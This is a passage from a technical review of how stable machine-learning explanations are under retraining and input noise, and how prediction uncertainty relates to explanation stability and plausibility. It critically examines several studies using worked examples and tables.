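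The people agreed with each other more than the models did when only the most important word in each explanation was counted, but the models agreed more when all the words were. The models' explanations were more alike for news than for opinion. As more words were included, the models' scores levelled off between 0.6 and 0.8 for news and between 0.4 and 0.5 for opinion. The people were slightly more consistent on opinion, perhaps because opinion articles contain more obvious signs of a point of view.

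Part of the difference between the human and model explanations comes from their format. People marked whole phrases and left most words blank, while relevance propagation gives every word its own score. When Bogaert and colleagues rounded the models' scores to the same four levels as the human marks, the two correlated more strongly. They warn that this may not mean the reasoning is more alike, because rounding creates ties, which alone can raise a correlation.

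The choice of excerpts probably favoured the human annotators, because all ten came from the 16 out of 60 that every student had put in the same class. The annotators might also have disagreed more about the reasons if the articles had been more ambiguous.

### Length, word order and marker words

News articles differ in too many ways to show what makes an explanation unstable, so Loncour (2025) built artificial tasks for his master's thesis at UCLouvain, *Explainability and machine learning (for text)*. He took English sentences from Wikipedia that contained a first name and made two copies of each, one with "John" and one with "James". The models had to classify each sentence by its name, which nothing else in the sentence could reveal. For each task, he fine-tuned 100 models with different seeds from RoBERTa, the English counterpart of CamemBERT. The models had practically perfect accuracy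 and agreed on every text he explained.

For ten-word texts, the explanations were nearly identical. The name was the most relevant word in every model for all 100 texts, and the scores were close to 1. This shows that relevance propagation doesn't produce unstable explanations for every task.

Texts of 50 words scored slightly lower, and Loncour attributes this to the small, random relevance that every irrelevant word receives. Some of the drop comes from how the score is calculated. Suppose that, whatever the text's length, the name has an average relevance of 1, every other word has an average of 0, and each word has an explanation variance of 0.001. Then S is $(n-1)/n^2$ for a text of n words, which is 0.09 for ten words and 0.0196 for 50. The score, √(S/(S + N)), falls from 0.994 to 0.975, even though each word's relevance is as stable as before. A lower correlation for a longer text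 is therefore weak evidence that the models disagree more about it.

Shuffling the words also lowered the scores slightly in the short texts, even though word order is irrelevant to the task. In the long texts, the scores with and without shuffling largely overlapped. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert, 2026) reports the same effect for 80 short texts, and the difference was significant in all but one.

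Marker words had a much larger effect. Loncour and colleagues kept "John" in one class and removed it from the other, so the models could recognise the second class only by the name's absence. In texts of about 50 words, the explanations of that class had an average score of about 0.6, and the lowest was 0.45. When the name was replaced with a random word instead of deleted, the scores were around 0.7. The new word often didn't fit the sentence, so it gave the models an unintended clue and became the most relevant word on average.

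Despite the low scores, the models may all have based their predictions on the same thing, the absence of "John". Relevance propagation can only score words that are present, so it distributes the relevance over words that don't matter, and the distribution can change with the seed. Something similar may happen with news articles if models recognise one class partly by the absence of certain words.

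### Whether harder tasks have less stable explanations

Loncour also compared the news task with a classifier of French film reviews and concluded that a task's difficulty is unrelated to the stability of its explanations. The task without a marker word supports this, because the models solved it almost perfectly but their explanations were still unstable.

The 2026 paper, which Loncour also co-wrote, is harder to reconcile with that conclusion. It compares the news task, where accuracy was about 96%, with classifying scientific abstracts as astrophysics or number theory, where accuracy was 99.8%. The difference in stability between these tasks was the largest in the paper, larger than the effects of marker words or word order. The paper tentatively attributes this difference to the more distinctive vocabulary of the scientific abstracts and notes that accuracy was higher on the easier task.

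The two results are compatible if distinctive words affect explanation stability more than task difficulty does. Such words usually make a task easier and give every model the same thing to highlight, so accuracy and stability would often rise together. A task like the one with the missing name would have high accuracy but unstable explanations, because it is easy but gives the models nothing to highlight. But the comparison can't confirm this, because the scientific abstracts were also in English and less than half as long as the news articles.

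All these experiments use relevance propagation, and another method might rank the tasks differently. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* reports that changing the attribution method in chest X-ray experiments reversed the ranking of networks by stability.

### Agreement on the class and prediction variance

The UCLouvain group selected inputs by class, not by probability. If all the models classify a text as news, their probabilities for news lie between 0.5 and 1, and the prediction variance can range from 0 to 0.0625. It is highest when half the models give a probability barely above 0.5 and the other half give 1. Without the selection, the maximum would be 0.25. The 2023 study doesn't report the probabilities for its two texts, so the first text may have had less stable explanations because the models' confidence varied more, or for an unrelated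 reason.

The selection also removes the texts on which the models disagree most, so the study could miss a link between prediction variance and unstable explanations even if one exists across the whole test set.

How Bogaert and colleagues compared explanations further weakens the link between prediction variance and explanation stability. They describe relevance scores that add up to 1 whatever the output, so completeness doesn't tie the scores to the prediction. The correlation they used also ignores the overall size of an explanation.

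The artificial tasks are more informative. The models that looked for "John" were almost always right about both classes, so their probabilities were probably close to 0 or 1 and their prediction variance close to zero. Yet their explanations were stable for only one class. If the probabilities were that extreme, low prediction variance did not guarantee a stable explanation.

The only evidence about high prediction variance comes from one excerpt in the comparison with annotators. All 42 people classified it as opinion, but 57 of the 100 models classified it as news. The explanations gave most relevance to a quotation for the models that chose news, and to a phrase meaning "to be right to" for those that chose opinion. The two groups' most relevant words hardly overlapped, but their explanations were for different classes, so they would probably have differed even if all the models had processed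 the text in the same way.

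## Text classifiers given noisy input

The French news classifiers were given identical texts and differed in their random seeds. In *Investigating the Impact of Model Instability on Explanations and Uncertainty*, Marjanović, Augenstein and Lioma (2024) instead added typing errors, synonyms and blanks to the input of classifiers they had already trained, to find out whether a classifier's uncertainty about a text indicates how good its explanation is. They judged quality mainly by plausibility, the agreement between an explanation and the words that people mark as important, and measured stability separately.

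### Models, texts and noise

They fine-tuned five pre-trained language models. BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA have 110 to 125 million parameters and are encoders, which read the whole text at once. GPT-2 medium and OPT-350M have about 350 million parameters and are decoders, which process each word using only the words before it. At least two annotators had marked the important words in each test text.

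| Dataset | Task | Training texts | Test texts with marked words | Accuracy without added noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | sentiment of film reviews | 67,349 | 62 | 91–96% |
| SemEval | sentiment of tweets | 4,133 | 1,659 | 91–94% |
| HateXplain | hate speech | 15,383 | 1,142 | 66–70% |

The models that Marjanović and colleagues describe as trained with noise are the SemEval and HateXplain classifiers, whose training texts came from social media and already contained slang and odd spellings. The researchers did not add any noise to the training data.

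At test time they altered between 5% and 95% of the words in a text, using one of seven kinds of change. They chose the words at random, started with those that people had marked, or started with those that a gradient-based estimate ranked as most influential.

They measured predictive uncertainty as the entropy of the classifier's output probabilities, and epistemic uncertainty as the entropy under Monte Carlo dropout. If the second score is the entropy of the averaged prediction, it also includes aleatoric uncertainty.

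The explanations came from Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, Guided Backpropagation, and the gradient multiplied by the input. To score plausibility, they ranked the words by attribution and calculated the average precision. If people marked R words, and the i-th of them to appear in the ranking has rank $r_i$, this is

$$\mathrm{AP}=\frac1R\sum_{i=1}^{R}\frac{i}{r_i}.$$

It equals 1 if all the marked words rank above all the others.

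### Effects of the noise

The examples in the table come from an SST-2 sentence, "an artful intelligent film that stays within the confines of a well-established genre". Marjanović and colleagues plot the effects as curves and report no numbers for individual kinds of noise, so the comparison is qualitative.

| Change | What happens to "artful" | Loss of accuracy and plausibility | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
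| Neighbouring key | artdul | usually among the smallest | rises little |
| Synonym | disingenous | usually among the smallest | rises little |
| Random letter inserted or substituted | artfuVl | similar to neighbouring keys, often somewhat larger | rises roughly in step with the errors |
| Digits and symbols for letters | @r7ful | large on SST-2 and HateXplain, moderate on SemEval | hardly rises for BERT on SST-2, falls on HateXplain |
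| Placeholder for an unknown word | word disappears | large | rises too little on SST-2, falls on HateXplain for most models |
| Placeholder for a masked word | word disappears | usually largest | usually changes most, but falls on HateXplain for most models |

The mild effect of synonyms is hard to interpret. Marjanović and colleagues write that they could replace only about 16% of the words in the film reviews and 18% in the tweets. If so, a text at a nominal noise level of 50% contained far fewer changes than a masked text at the same level. But they then describe the affected words as mostly rare words, slang and misspellings, so the percentages may instead be the share they could not replace. Some of the synonyms also change the meaning of the text. For example, "disingenuous" turns praise for the film into criticism.

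Altering the human-marked words first reduced accuracy the most. Marjanović and colleagues use this result to justify judging explanations by human marks. It shows that these words matter to the classifiers on average, but a classifier may still rely on other words in a particular text. An explanation that correctly identifies those other words would score low on plausibility.

### Uncertainty and plausibility

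For each dataset, classifier and explanation method, they calculated the rank correlation between uncertainty and plausibility across texts. If explanations were less plausible for uncertain predictions, the correlations would be negative. The table gives the range across all classifiers, explanation methods and uncertainty scores. The first two columns of results cover only correctly classified texts, while the last also includes misclassified texts.

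| Dataset | Original texts | Original and noisy texts together | 90% or 95% of words altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | −0.37 to 0.12 | −0.38 to 0.00 | −0.32 to 0.09 |
| SemEval | 0.18 to 0.25 | 0.12 to 0.17 | 0.06 to 0.11 |
| HateXplain | 0.21 to 0.57 | 0.10 to 0.45 | −0.09 to 0.14 |

The correlations for the original film reviews are very imprecise. With 62 texts, chance alone often produces values between −0.25 and 0.25, and only two of the 40 correlations lie outside this range. The correlations become consistently negative once the noisy texts are included, but adding noise to a review tends to raise uncertainty and lower plausibility. Mixing noise levels therefore produces a negative correlation even if the two are unrelated within each level.

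The positive correlations on the two social media datasets are more surprising. Marjanović and colleagues suggest that classifiers trained on noisy text may be better at finding the important words when they are uncertain. The experiment can't establish this, because the datasets also differ in task, size and annotators. They leave a direct test, training the same classifier with and without noise, to future work.

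They also suggest that noise could have caused the positive correlation on HateXplain, where masking and digit substitution lowered both uncertainty and plausibility. But the correlation was already positive, and generally stronger, in the original texts, so noise can't be the main cause.

The plausibility score may account for part of the correlation between uncertainty and plausibility. A random ranking of 13 words has an expected average precision of 0.37 if people marked three of them and 0.56 if they marked six. If texts with a larger share of marked words also tend to be harder to classify, uncertainty and plausibility will rise together regardless of the explanation method. On SemEval, all five classifiers and all four methods gave correlations between 0.18 and 0.25, which seems to reflect the tweets more than the explanations. Subtracting the score expected by chance from each text's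 plausibility would show how much of the correlation remains.

The differences between explanation methods are less certain than the ranges. For OPT, Guided Backpropagation and gradient times input have identical printed correlations on every dataset, as do Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. Different methods are unlikely to match like this, so some columns may be mislabelled.

### Plausible but unstable, stable but implausible

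Mikriukov and colleagues found that explanations were less stable for more uncertain predictions on tabular and image data. A positive correlation between uncertainty and plausibility doesn't contradict this, because a plausible explanation can still be unstable.

Suppose people marked "artful", "intelligent" and "well-established" in the film review, and someone then mistyped "stays". The table gives made-up attributions for two classifiers before and after the typo. It omits the remaining words, which have no influence.

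| Word | Marked by people | Classifier 1, before | Classifier 1, after | Classifier 2, before | Classifier 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| artful | yes | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| intelligent | yes | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| well-established | yes | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| film | no | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| genre | no | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| confines | no | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

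Both of Classifier 1's explanations are perfectly plausible, with an average precision of 1 over these six words. But the most important word changes between them, and their attributions have a correlation of only 0.20. Classifier 2's explanations are nearly identical, with a correlation of 0.997, but their average precision is 0.38, the lowest possible value when three of the six words are marked.

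Plausibility and stability are not entirely independent. If two explanations both have an average precision of 1, the same three words must rank highest in both, so the order can change only among those three and among the remaining words. Lower plausibility allows larger changes.

In the experiments, GPT-2 and OPT resembled classifier 2 when explained with SmoothGrad. Their explanations hardly changed when noise was added, but agreed poorly with the human marks even without noise. Cases like classifier 1 could be common among uncertain predictions. A tweet that contains both praise and criticism is hard to classify, and people may mark the words for both. If the classifier also relies on these words, its explanation is plausible, but a small change could shift most of the credit from one word to another.

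The two kinds of study also create uncertainty differently. Marjanović and colleagues add noise to simulate epistemic uncertainty, since unfamiliar spellings resemble inputs missing from the training data. They use dropout to sample networks for one of their uncertainty scores, but they don't compare those networks' explanations. They therefore don't measure explanation variance, which differed greatly among the text classifiers that Loncour and colleagues retrained.

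Noise can also remove information. If "artful" and "intelligent" disappear from the review, even an ideal classifier should be less certain about the sentiment. Some of the added uncertainty is then aleatoric, and more training data wouldn't reduce that part. The explanation should also change, because two of the words it depended on are gone.

### Unstable explanations as a warning of overconfidence

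Marjanović and colleagues measured input stability as the Pearson correlation between the attributions for the original text and those for the same text with 5% of its words altered. Integrated Gradients was the most stable method overall for BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. SmoothGrad was more stable than Integrated Gradients for GPT-2, and both SmoothGrad and Guided Backpropagation were more stable than it for OPT.

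They conclude that the advantage of Integrated Gradients holds only for smaller language models. However, their three smaller models are encoders and their two larger ones are decoders, so the difference could equally come from the architecture. Even the larger models are very small by current standards.

The stability scores may also be too high for short texts. At the 5% level, the procedure leaves any text with fewer than 20 words unchanged, because 5% of it is less than one word. The film review above has 13 words and first changes at the 10% level. If such unchanged texts stayed in the average, each contributed a correlation of exactly 1.

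The most useful result is that explanation stability gave some indication of errors when uncertainty barely rose. On SST-2, replacing letters with digits sharply reduced BERT's accuracy but barely changed either uncertainty score. BERT's explanations were less stable under this noise than under synonyms or keyboard errors. RoBERTa was generally overconfident, and its uncertainty rose only slightly even when its accuracy fell as much as that of the other models. Its explanations were less stable when placeholders for unknown words replaced parts of the text.

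Marjanović and colleagues argue that unstable explanations can reveal an unstable classifier when its uncertainty score doesn't. The most stable explanation method isn't necessarily the best for this purpose. SmoothGrad is less suitable because its averaging makes its explanations similarly stable under all kinds of noise, whether or not the noise harms accuracy.

This evidence compares kinds of noise, not individual texts. It shows that the noise that harms accuracy most also tends to disturb explanations more, but it doesn't show that a text with an unstable explanation is more likely to be misclassified. A test of that would compare texts with equal uncertainty scores and check whether those with less stable explanations are misclassified more often. In practice, a text may also already be noisy, with no clean version for comparison. One would then have to add more noise and see how much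 the explanation changes, which requires at least two explanations per text.

### Larger language models

None of the 2025 and 2026 studies discussed here compares a larger language model's uncertainty about each input with the stability of its explanations, although others may. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) come fairly close in *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, where they measured input stability in models with up to 70 billion parameters and checked whether the predicted class stayed the same.

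The experiment applied six kinds of noise, each at three levels, to 200 texts from each of three datasets (SST-2, IMDB film reviews and AG News articles), producing 18 altered versions of each text. Each explanation scored a word by how far the probability of the predicted class fell when that word alone was removed. The table shows how often the most important word changed after noise was added, averaged over the datasets.

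| Model | Parameters | Class unchanged | Top word changed | Top word changed when the class did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 110 million | 99.2% | 47.5% | 47.1% |
| RoBERTa | 125 million | 100% | 46.5% | 46.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 96.1% | 14.7% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 96.3% | 15.0% | 13.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 billion | 96.8% | 11.9% | 10.5% |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 98.5% | 8.3% | 7.5% |

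The type of noise strongly affected how often the top word changed. When words were missing, it changed in 83% of cases for the encoders and 20% for the larger decoders. With synonyms or translation into German and back, it changed in 2% to 3% of cases for both groups, which fits the mild effect of synonyms in the smaller models.

The encoders' results are suspicious. RoBERTa's predicted class never changed on any dataset, even with a fifth of the words deleted, and Zhang and colleagues don't report its accuracy or whether they fine-tuned it. A classifier with an untrained final layer would show the same combination of stable classes and unstable explanations. It would give nearly the same output for every text, so its class would rarely change and tiny fluctuations would determine its most important word.

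The larger models may have the opposite problem. If a model's probability for a class stays at 1.000 whichever word is removed, every word has an importance of zero. The procedure breaks ties in a fixed way, for example by choosing the leftmost word. The first word could then be the "explanation" both before and after the noise, which would make the explanation look perfectly stable. Looking only at texts whose class stayed the same doesn't rule this out, but reporting stability separately for different levels of confidence would. It would also show whether uncertain predictions have less stable explanations.

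Uncertainty predicts whether answers are stable, at least in one medical model. *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) covers a model that answers questions about chest X-rays. After fine-tuning, rewording the question changed 114 of 861 answers. An answer that changed had higher entropy, the measure of uncertainty, than one that didn't with a probability of 0.82. Leaving out the most uncertain fifth of the questions reduced the share of changed answers from 12.1% to 5.7%. The experiment did not examine explanations, which can change even when the answer stays the same.

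For each word a reasoning model generates, *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) compares the entropy of the next-word prediction with the entropy of the attention over the preceding text, which measures how widely that attention is spread. The correlation is weak, and words with similar predictive entropy can have very different attention entropy. Attention entropy is closer to a measure of explanation length than of stability, and attention weights are at best a rough guide to what determined the output.

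*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that larger language models' written explanations of their own answers may change when the same prompt is run again. Random sampling of the output affects attributions too. Shapley values have their guaranteed properties only if the same input always gives the same output, and *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) examines which of these properties still hold when the output varies.

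The most detailed numbers on models' explanations of their own answers come from an older paper, *Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models*. Tanneru, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2023) tested InstructGPT, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 100 questions from each of five datasets of arithmetic and common-sense problems. They compared a model's explanations across ten rewordings of a question, and across five answers sampled at a temperature of 1, a setting that makes the output vary. When asked, the models reported an average confidence of 94% in their explanations, so these ratings hardly distinguished reliable explanations from unreliable ones.

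Tanneru and colleagues report that step-by-step explanations were more consistent when the answer was correct, but in their own tests the difference was significant in only four of ten comparisons for InstructGPT and none of ten for GPT-3.5. They also report that more consistent explanations were more faithful, but they base this on averages for the five datasets, not on individual questions.

Correctness is also only a rough proxy for certainty, and the measure of consistency includes cases where the answer changed. An explanation for the answer 6 will naturally differ from one for the answer 28. Comparing only explanations that lead to the same answer would show whether uncertain models give less consistent reasons for it.

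*Cycles of Thought* (2024) estimates a model's confidence from its explanations. The method samples several explanations for a question, gives more weight to those that are logically consistent with the question, and calculates how strongly they support each answer. Because the confidence score is calculated from the explanations, any correlation between the score and the explanations' consistency would partly result from the method. An independent test would need an uncertainty score that doesn't use the explanations, such as the entropy of the answer probabilities.

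## Using prediction variance to decide which explanations to trust

Mikriukov and colleagues tested whether prediction variance can show in advance which explanations will be unstable, using four tabular datasets and one set of photographs. They measured input stability, so an explanation they found stable could still change after retraining.

### Routing, withholding and their cost

Two proposed uses of prediction variance are routing and withholding. Both compare each input's variance with a threshold. Routing explains every input but uses a slower, more thorough method when the variance is above the threshold. Withholding gives no explanation for those high-variance inputs, which saves computation and avoids showing people explanations that are likely to be fragile.

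Let m be the number of model evaluations needed to estimate the variance, d the number needed for one explanation, and ν the share of inputs whose explanation is withheld. The cost relative to explaining every input is

$$q=\frac md+(1-\nu).$$

For a neural network with 50 dropout passes and LIME explanations that take 5,000 evaluations each, withholding half of the explanations takes 50/5,000 + 0.5 = 0.51 of the compute needed to explain every prediction. The filter saves compute once it withholds more than 1% of the explanations. By contrast, Integrated Gradients with 50 steps needs about as many evaluations as the 50 dropout passes, so withholding half would take about 1.5 times as much compute as explaining everything. A random forest's variance comes with its prediction, but TreeSHAP is so fast that Mikriukov and colleagues themselves think filtering may not be worthwhile.

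They did not test routing. Extra computation helps only if the instability comes from the faster method's approximations. TreeSHAP is exact, so if its explanation of an uncertain input changes under noise, the forest itself responds differently to the noisy input, and a slower way of computing the same values would give the same change.

*Selective Explanations* (2024) tests a form of routing in which a fast explainer handles most inputs, and those it is expected to explain poorly get more model evaluations. In experiments with language models and tabular classifiers, this improved the worst explanations. However, the method selects inputs by the expected quality of the fast explanation, so the experiments don't show that prediction variance would identify the poorly explained inputs.

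### Comparing noise levels

The tabular datasets cover wine quality, seven varieties of dry bean, two varieties of rice, and the location of proteins in *E. coli* bacteria. Mikriukov and colleagues trained five types of model on each dataset. They estimated the variance from 20 logistic regressions trained on resampled data, the 100 trees of a random forest, or 50 dropout passes through a small neural network. The other two types, LightGBM and CatBoost, are versions of gradient boosted trees that have no quick variance estimate of their own, so the researchers used a separate random forest to estimate it. This estimate can be misleading where the forest and the boosted model draw the boundary between classes differently.

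In their main correlation analysis, they added noise at seven strengths to up to 100 test samples. For each strength, they calculated the average prediction variance and the average Kendall's τ between a sample's explanations with and without noise. The rank correlation between these two averages across the seven strengths was strongly negative for nearly all combinations of dataset, model and explanation method. Randomly exchanging feature values between samples gave the weakest correlations, and the small *E. coli* dataset gave weaker ones than the others.

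These correlations do not compare one sample with another. Two invented samples show why that matters. Each cell gives the prediction variance, then the explanation's stability.

| Noise | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.01, 0.60 | 0.05, 0.90 | 0.03, 0.75 |
| Medium | 0.02, 0.40 | 0.06, 0.80 | 0.04, 0.60 |
| Strong | 0.03, 0.20 | 0.07, 0.70 | 0.05, 0.45 |

Average variance and average stability have a correlation of −1 because noise raises variance and lowers stability. But at every noise level, sample 2 has both the higher variance and the more stable explanation. A filter that withheld explanations for high-variance predictions would therefore withhold the more stable one.

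Some of the correlations also come from very few points, because the study used only three or four adversarial attack strengths. With three points, a rank correlation can only be −1, −0.5, 0.5 or 1, and a random order has a one in six chance of giving −1.

The result for images has the same limitation. Mikriukov and colleagues trained a small convolutional network to classify photographs of tomato leaves as healthy or as having one of two diseases. At each of seven noise levels, they averaged the prediction variance over 100 test images, and did the same for the SSIM between heat maps with and without noise. The correlation between the two averages was −1.0 for both Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. Average variance rose and average stability fell at every step, but this doesn't show that the uncertain images were the ones with unstable heat maps. One of the seven levels is zero noise,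 where the Integrated Gradients maps must be identical.

The paper also shows a few individual images. Under the strongest noise, SSIM stayed above 0.47 for images with very low variance and was around 0.3 for images with high variance. This fits the claim, but the examples were picked from the two extremes. Correlating variance with SSIM across the 100 images at a single noise level would have been a proper test.

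### Comparing samples

The stratified test on tabular data is better evidence because it compares samples. It used random forests on the wine, bean and rice data. Mikriukov and colleagues divided the unaltered test samples into three equal groups by prediction variance and drew 50 from each. They added noise at three strengths, with ten random seeds for each, and averaged Kendall's τ between the SHAP explanations of the original and noisy samples.

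On all three datasets and at all three noise strengths, explanations were most stable in the low-variance group, somewhat less stable in the middle group and much less stable in the high-variance group. All groups received the same strengths of noise, and variance was measured on the original samples, so differences in noise can't explain the result.

Low confidence could explain it, though. The trees were up to 15 levels deep, and trees this deep often end in leaves that contain training examples of only one class, so they output a probability of 0 or 1. If every tree does this, then $p_t^2=p_t$, and the prediction variance becomes

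$$V(x)=\frac1T\sum_t p_t^2-\bar p^2=\bar p\,(1-\bar p).$$

With two classes, as in the wine and rice data, sorting samples by this variance is the same as sorting them by confidence. The standard formula then gives zero aleatoric uncertainty, even for a wine whose quality experts would disagree about. The test therefore can't show whether disagreement between models matters beyond low confidence. The 2021 ensemble study on tabular data had the same problem.

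Low confidence alone may also make SHAP rankings less stable. SHAP attributions sum to the difference between the prediction and the average output (completeness), so a confident prediction, which is usually far from the average, must have some large attributions. When a prediction is close to the average, all its attributions may be small, and a slight change can reorder them.

### What the filter gains

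Mikriukov and colleagues tested withholding on 500 test samples per dataset at ten noise strengths. They averaged the results of five noisy copies of each sample at each strength, giving 5,000 cases per dataset. They then withheld the explanations for the cases with the highest variance. The table shows average stability, measured by Kendall's τ, when they withheld half of the explanations. The last column follows from the two before it because the overall average is the average of the two halves.

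| Model and explanation method | Data | All cases | Half kept | Half withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, TreeSHAP | Wine | 0.740 | 0.777 | 0.703 |
| Random forest, TreeSHAP | Bean | 0.821 | 0.937 | 0.705 |
| Random forest, TreeSHAP | Rice | 0.879 | 0.965 | 0.793 |
| Neural network, LIME | Wine | 0.747 | 0.725 | 0.769 |
| Neural network, LIME | Bean | 0.635 | 0.692 | 0.578 |
| Neural network, LIME | Rice | 0.751 | 0.811 | 0.691 |

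The filter worked well for the forests on the bean and rice data. For the neural network on the wine data, it kept the less stable half of the explanations. The paper describes stability there as nearly constant and says that filtering doesn't degrade quality, but average stability kept falling as more explanations were withheld, reaching 0.722 at 70%. The drop is small compared with the differences between cases, but withholding half the explanations would have saved half the computation without improving stability.

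An explanation also counted as stable if its τ was at least 0.7. The rice data have seven features and therefore 21 pairs, so this threshold allows about three pairs to change order. An explanation can therefore count as stable even if its most important feature changes.

With half of the explanations withheld, 73.5% of those kept were stable for wine, 99.6% for beans and 100% for rice. The filter's benefit depends on how many explanations were stable without it, which can be calculated from the share of all stable explanations that the filter kept. For rice, the paper reports that share as 57.0%. Since the kept half were all stable, about 88% (0.5/0.57) of all rice explanations were stable. The same arithmetic gives the values for wine and beans.

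| Data | Stable without a filter | Stable in the half kept | Stable in the half withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 65% | 73.5% | 55% |
| Bean | 81% | 99.6% | 63% |
| Rice | 88% | 100% | 75% |

For beans and rice, the filter removed nearly all the unstable explanations. But on every dataset, most of the explanations it withheld were stable. A higher variance threshold, which withholds fewer explanations, would be better for beans and rice. Withholding 30% of explanations left 98.9% of the rest stable for beans and 99.8% for rice. It also kept 85% of the stable explanations for beans and 80% for rice, instead of about 60%. For wine, even after withholding 90%, one in 15 of the remaining explanations was unstable.

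Part of the gain may come from mixing noise levels. The filter used the variance of the noisy copies, and noise tends to raise variance and lower stability. The filter could therefore raise average stability by withholding the noisiest copies of every sample, even if it could not separate fragile samples from robust ones. That would be useful in practice if real inputs vary in noise. But only results for a single noise level would show how well the filter separates fragile samples from robust ones.

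### Why the filter is weaker when most predictions are uncertain

Mikriukov and colleagues use the coefficient of variation of the prediction variances (their standard deviation divided by their mean) to explain why wine is harder. For the random forests, this coefficient is 0.50 for wine, 1.44 for rice and 1.57 for beans.

Three samples with variances of 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10 have a coefficient of variation of 0.2. All three are uncertain, so any threshold separates uncertain samples from slightly more uncertain ones, and small errors in estimating the variance can change their order. Variances of 0.001, 0.001 and 0.10 give a coefficient of 1.4, and a threshold can separate the two low-variance samples from the uncertain one. The paper attributes the low coefficient for wine to subjective quality ratings, which make nearly every prediction somewhat uncertain.

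The coefficient is easy to misread because it measures the spread of the variances relative to their mean. Multiplying it by the mean gives a standard deviation of 0.042 for wine and 0.037 for rice, so the wine variances are more spread out in absolute terms. The wine data seem to lack a large group of samples with a variance close to zero.

This group may be missing because the task is harder. The forest's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, was 0.81 on wine and at least 0.92 on the other two, so three datasets aren't enough to separate the effect of dispersion from that of difficulty. Logistic regression on the wine data would be a good test because its coefficient there is 1.40, almost the same as the forest's on rice. If dispersion is what matters, the filter should work well in that case, but the study does not include this combination.

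### Do confident predictions have more to lose?

Mikriukov and colleagues also claim that explanations of low-variance predictions are more faithful. They compared the 50 samples with the lowest variance, the 50 with the highest, and 50 chosen at random. In each sample, they replaced the top one to five SHAP features with their training medians and measured the squared change in the forest's log-odds. The change was much larger in the low-variance group, which they take to mean that SHAP identified the important features there and missed them in the high-variance group.

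A linear model shows that this doesn't follow. Suppose its log-odds are $2x_1+1.5x_2+0.5x_3$ and every median is zero. The SHAP values are then the three terms, which describe the model perfectly for any input.

| | Input (1, 1, 1) | Input (1, −1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP values | 2, 1.5, 0.5 | 2, −1.5, −0.5 |
| Log-odds | 4 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Squared change, top feature replaced | 4 | 4 |
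| Squared change, top two replaced | 12.25 | 0.25 |
| Squared change, all three replaced | 16 | 0 |

Both explanations are exact, but by this measure, replacing the top two features changes the confident prediction 49 times as much as the uncertain one. In the uncertain prediction, these features have opposite effects, so the effects of replacing them largely cancel out. The experimental result could therefore appear even if all the explanations were equally faithful.

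Using log-odds adds to the problem. Mikriukov and colleagues chose them because the probability of a confident prediction hardly changes when features change. But a fall from 0.99 to 0.5 changes the log-odds by 4.6, while a fall from 0.6 to 0.5 changes them by 0.4. Once squared, the first change is about 130 times the second. If all the trees agree, the log-odds are infinite and need a cap, and the choice of cap affects the result.

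A fair test would also replace randomly chosen features of the same samples. The explanation of an uncertain prediction has worked if replacing its top features changes the prediction several times as much as replacing random ones, however small the change, and has failed if it changes the prediction no more. The study's "random" group consists of random samples, not random features, so it doesn't provide this comparison. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) defines the prediction gap on important features as the average absolute change in the prediction when noise is added to the top features. The same caution applies to this measure because it is also a raw change, which depends on how much the prediction can move.

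In another experiment, Mikriukov and colleagues added columns of pure noise to each dataset and retrained the models. They measured the share of total absolute attribution that went to the original features, which was higher for low-variance predictions than for high-variance ones. This isn't a test of faithfulness either, since a model that has overfitted does use the noise, and an accurate explanation should show it. The share also depends on the size of the original features' attributions. If the noise columns receive a total of 0.05 in each of two explanations, the original features' share is 90% where they receive 0.45 and 75% where they receive 0.15. The experiment still gives a practical reason for caution, because explanations of uncertain predictions would more often mislead a reader who wants to learn about wine or rice.

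### Treating epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty differently

A filter based on total uncertainty treats an unfamiliar input and an ambiguous one the same way. Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, propose handling them separately. If epistemic uncertainty is high, they reject the explanation and tell the user that the model lacks training data for this case. If only aleatoric uncertainty is high, they show a counterfactual explanation, a similar case from another class. They show ordinary attributions only when both kinds of uncertainty are low.

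They tested parts of this scheme on ten small tabular datasets, with a classifier that takes a vote among the seven most similar training examples. To measure the instability of a SHAP explanation, they drew 30 points within a distance of 0.1 of the input and took the largest ratio of the change in the explanation to the change in the input:

$$L(x)=\max_{\|x'-x\|\le 0.1}\frac{\|\phi(x')-\phi(x)\|}{\|x'-x\|}.$$

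They correlated this with aleatoric uncertainty, first for all test inputs and then after rejecting the 30% with the highest epistemic uncertainty. The averages below are over the ten datasets. The evidential method is a version of nearest neighbours that treats distant neighbours as weaker evidence.

| How they estimated uncertainty | Average correlation, all inputs | Average correlation, 30% rejected | Datasets where it rose | Datasets where it fell |
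|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential nearest neighbours | 0.21 | 0.43 | 8 | 0 |
| Distance to the centre of each class | 0.20 | 0.24 | 7 | 2 |
| Disagreement in a random forest | 0.32 | 0.27 | 4 | 5 |

The positive correlations mean that SHAP explanations tend to be less stable for ambiguous inputs. This supports the suspicion that low confidence accounts for part of the instability that prediction variance seems to predict. But the correlations are moderate, and without rejection they range from −0.31 to 0.68 across individual datasets.

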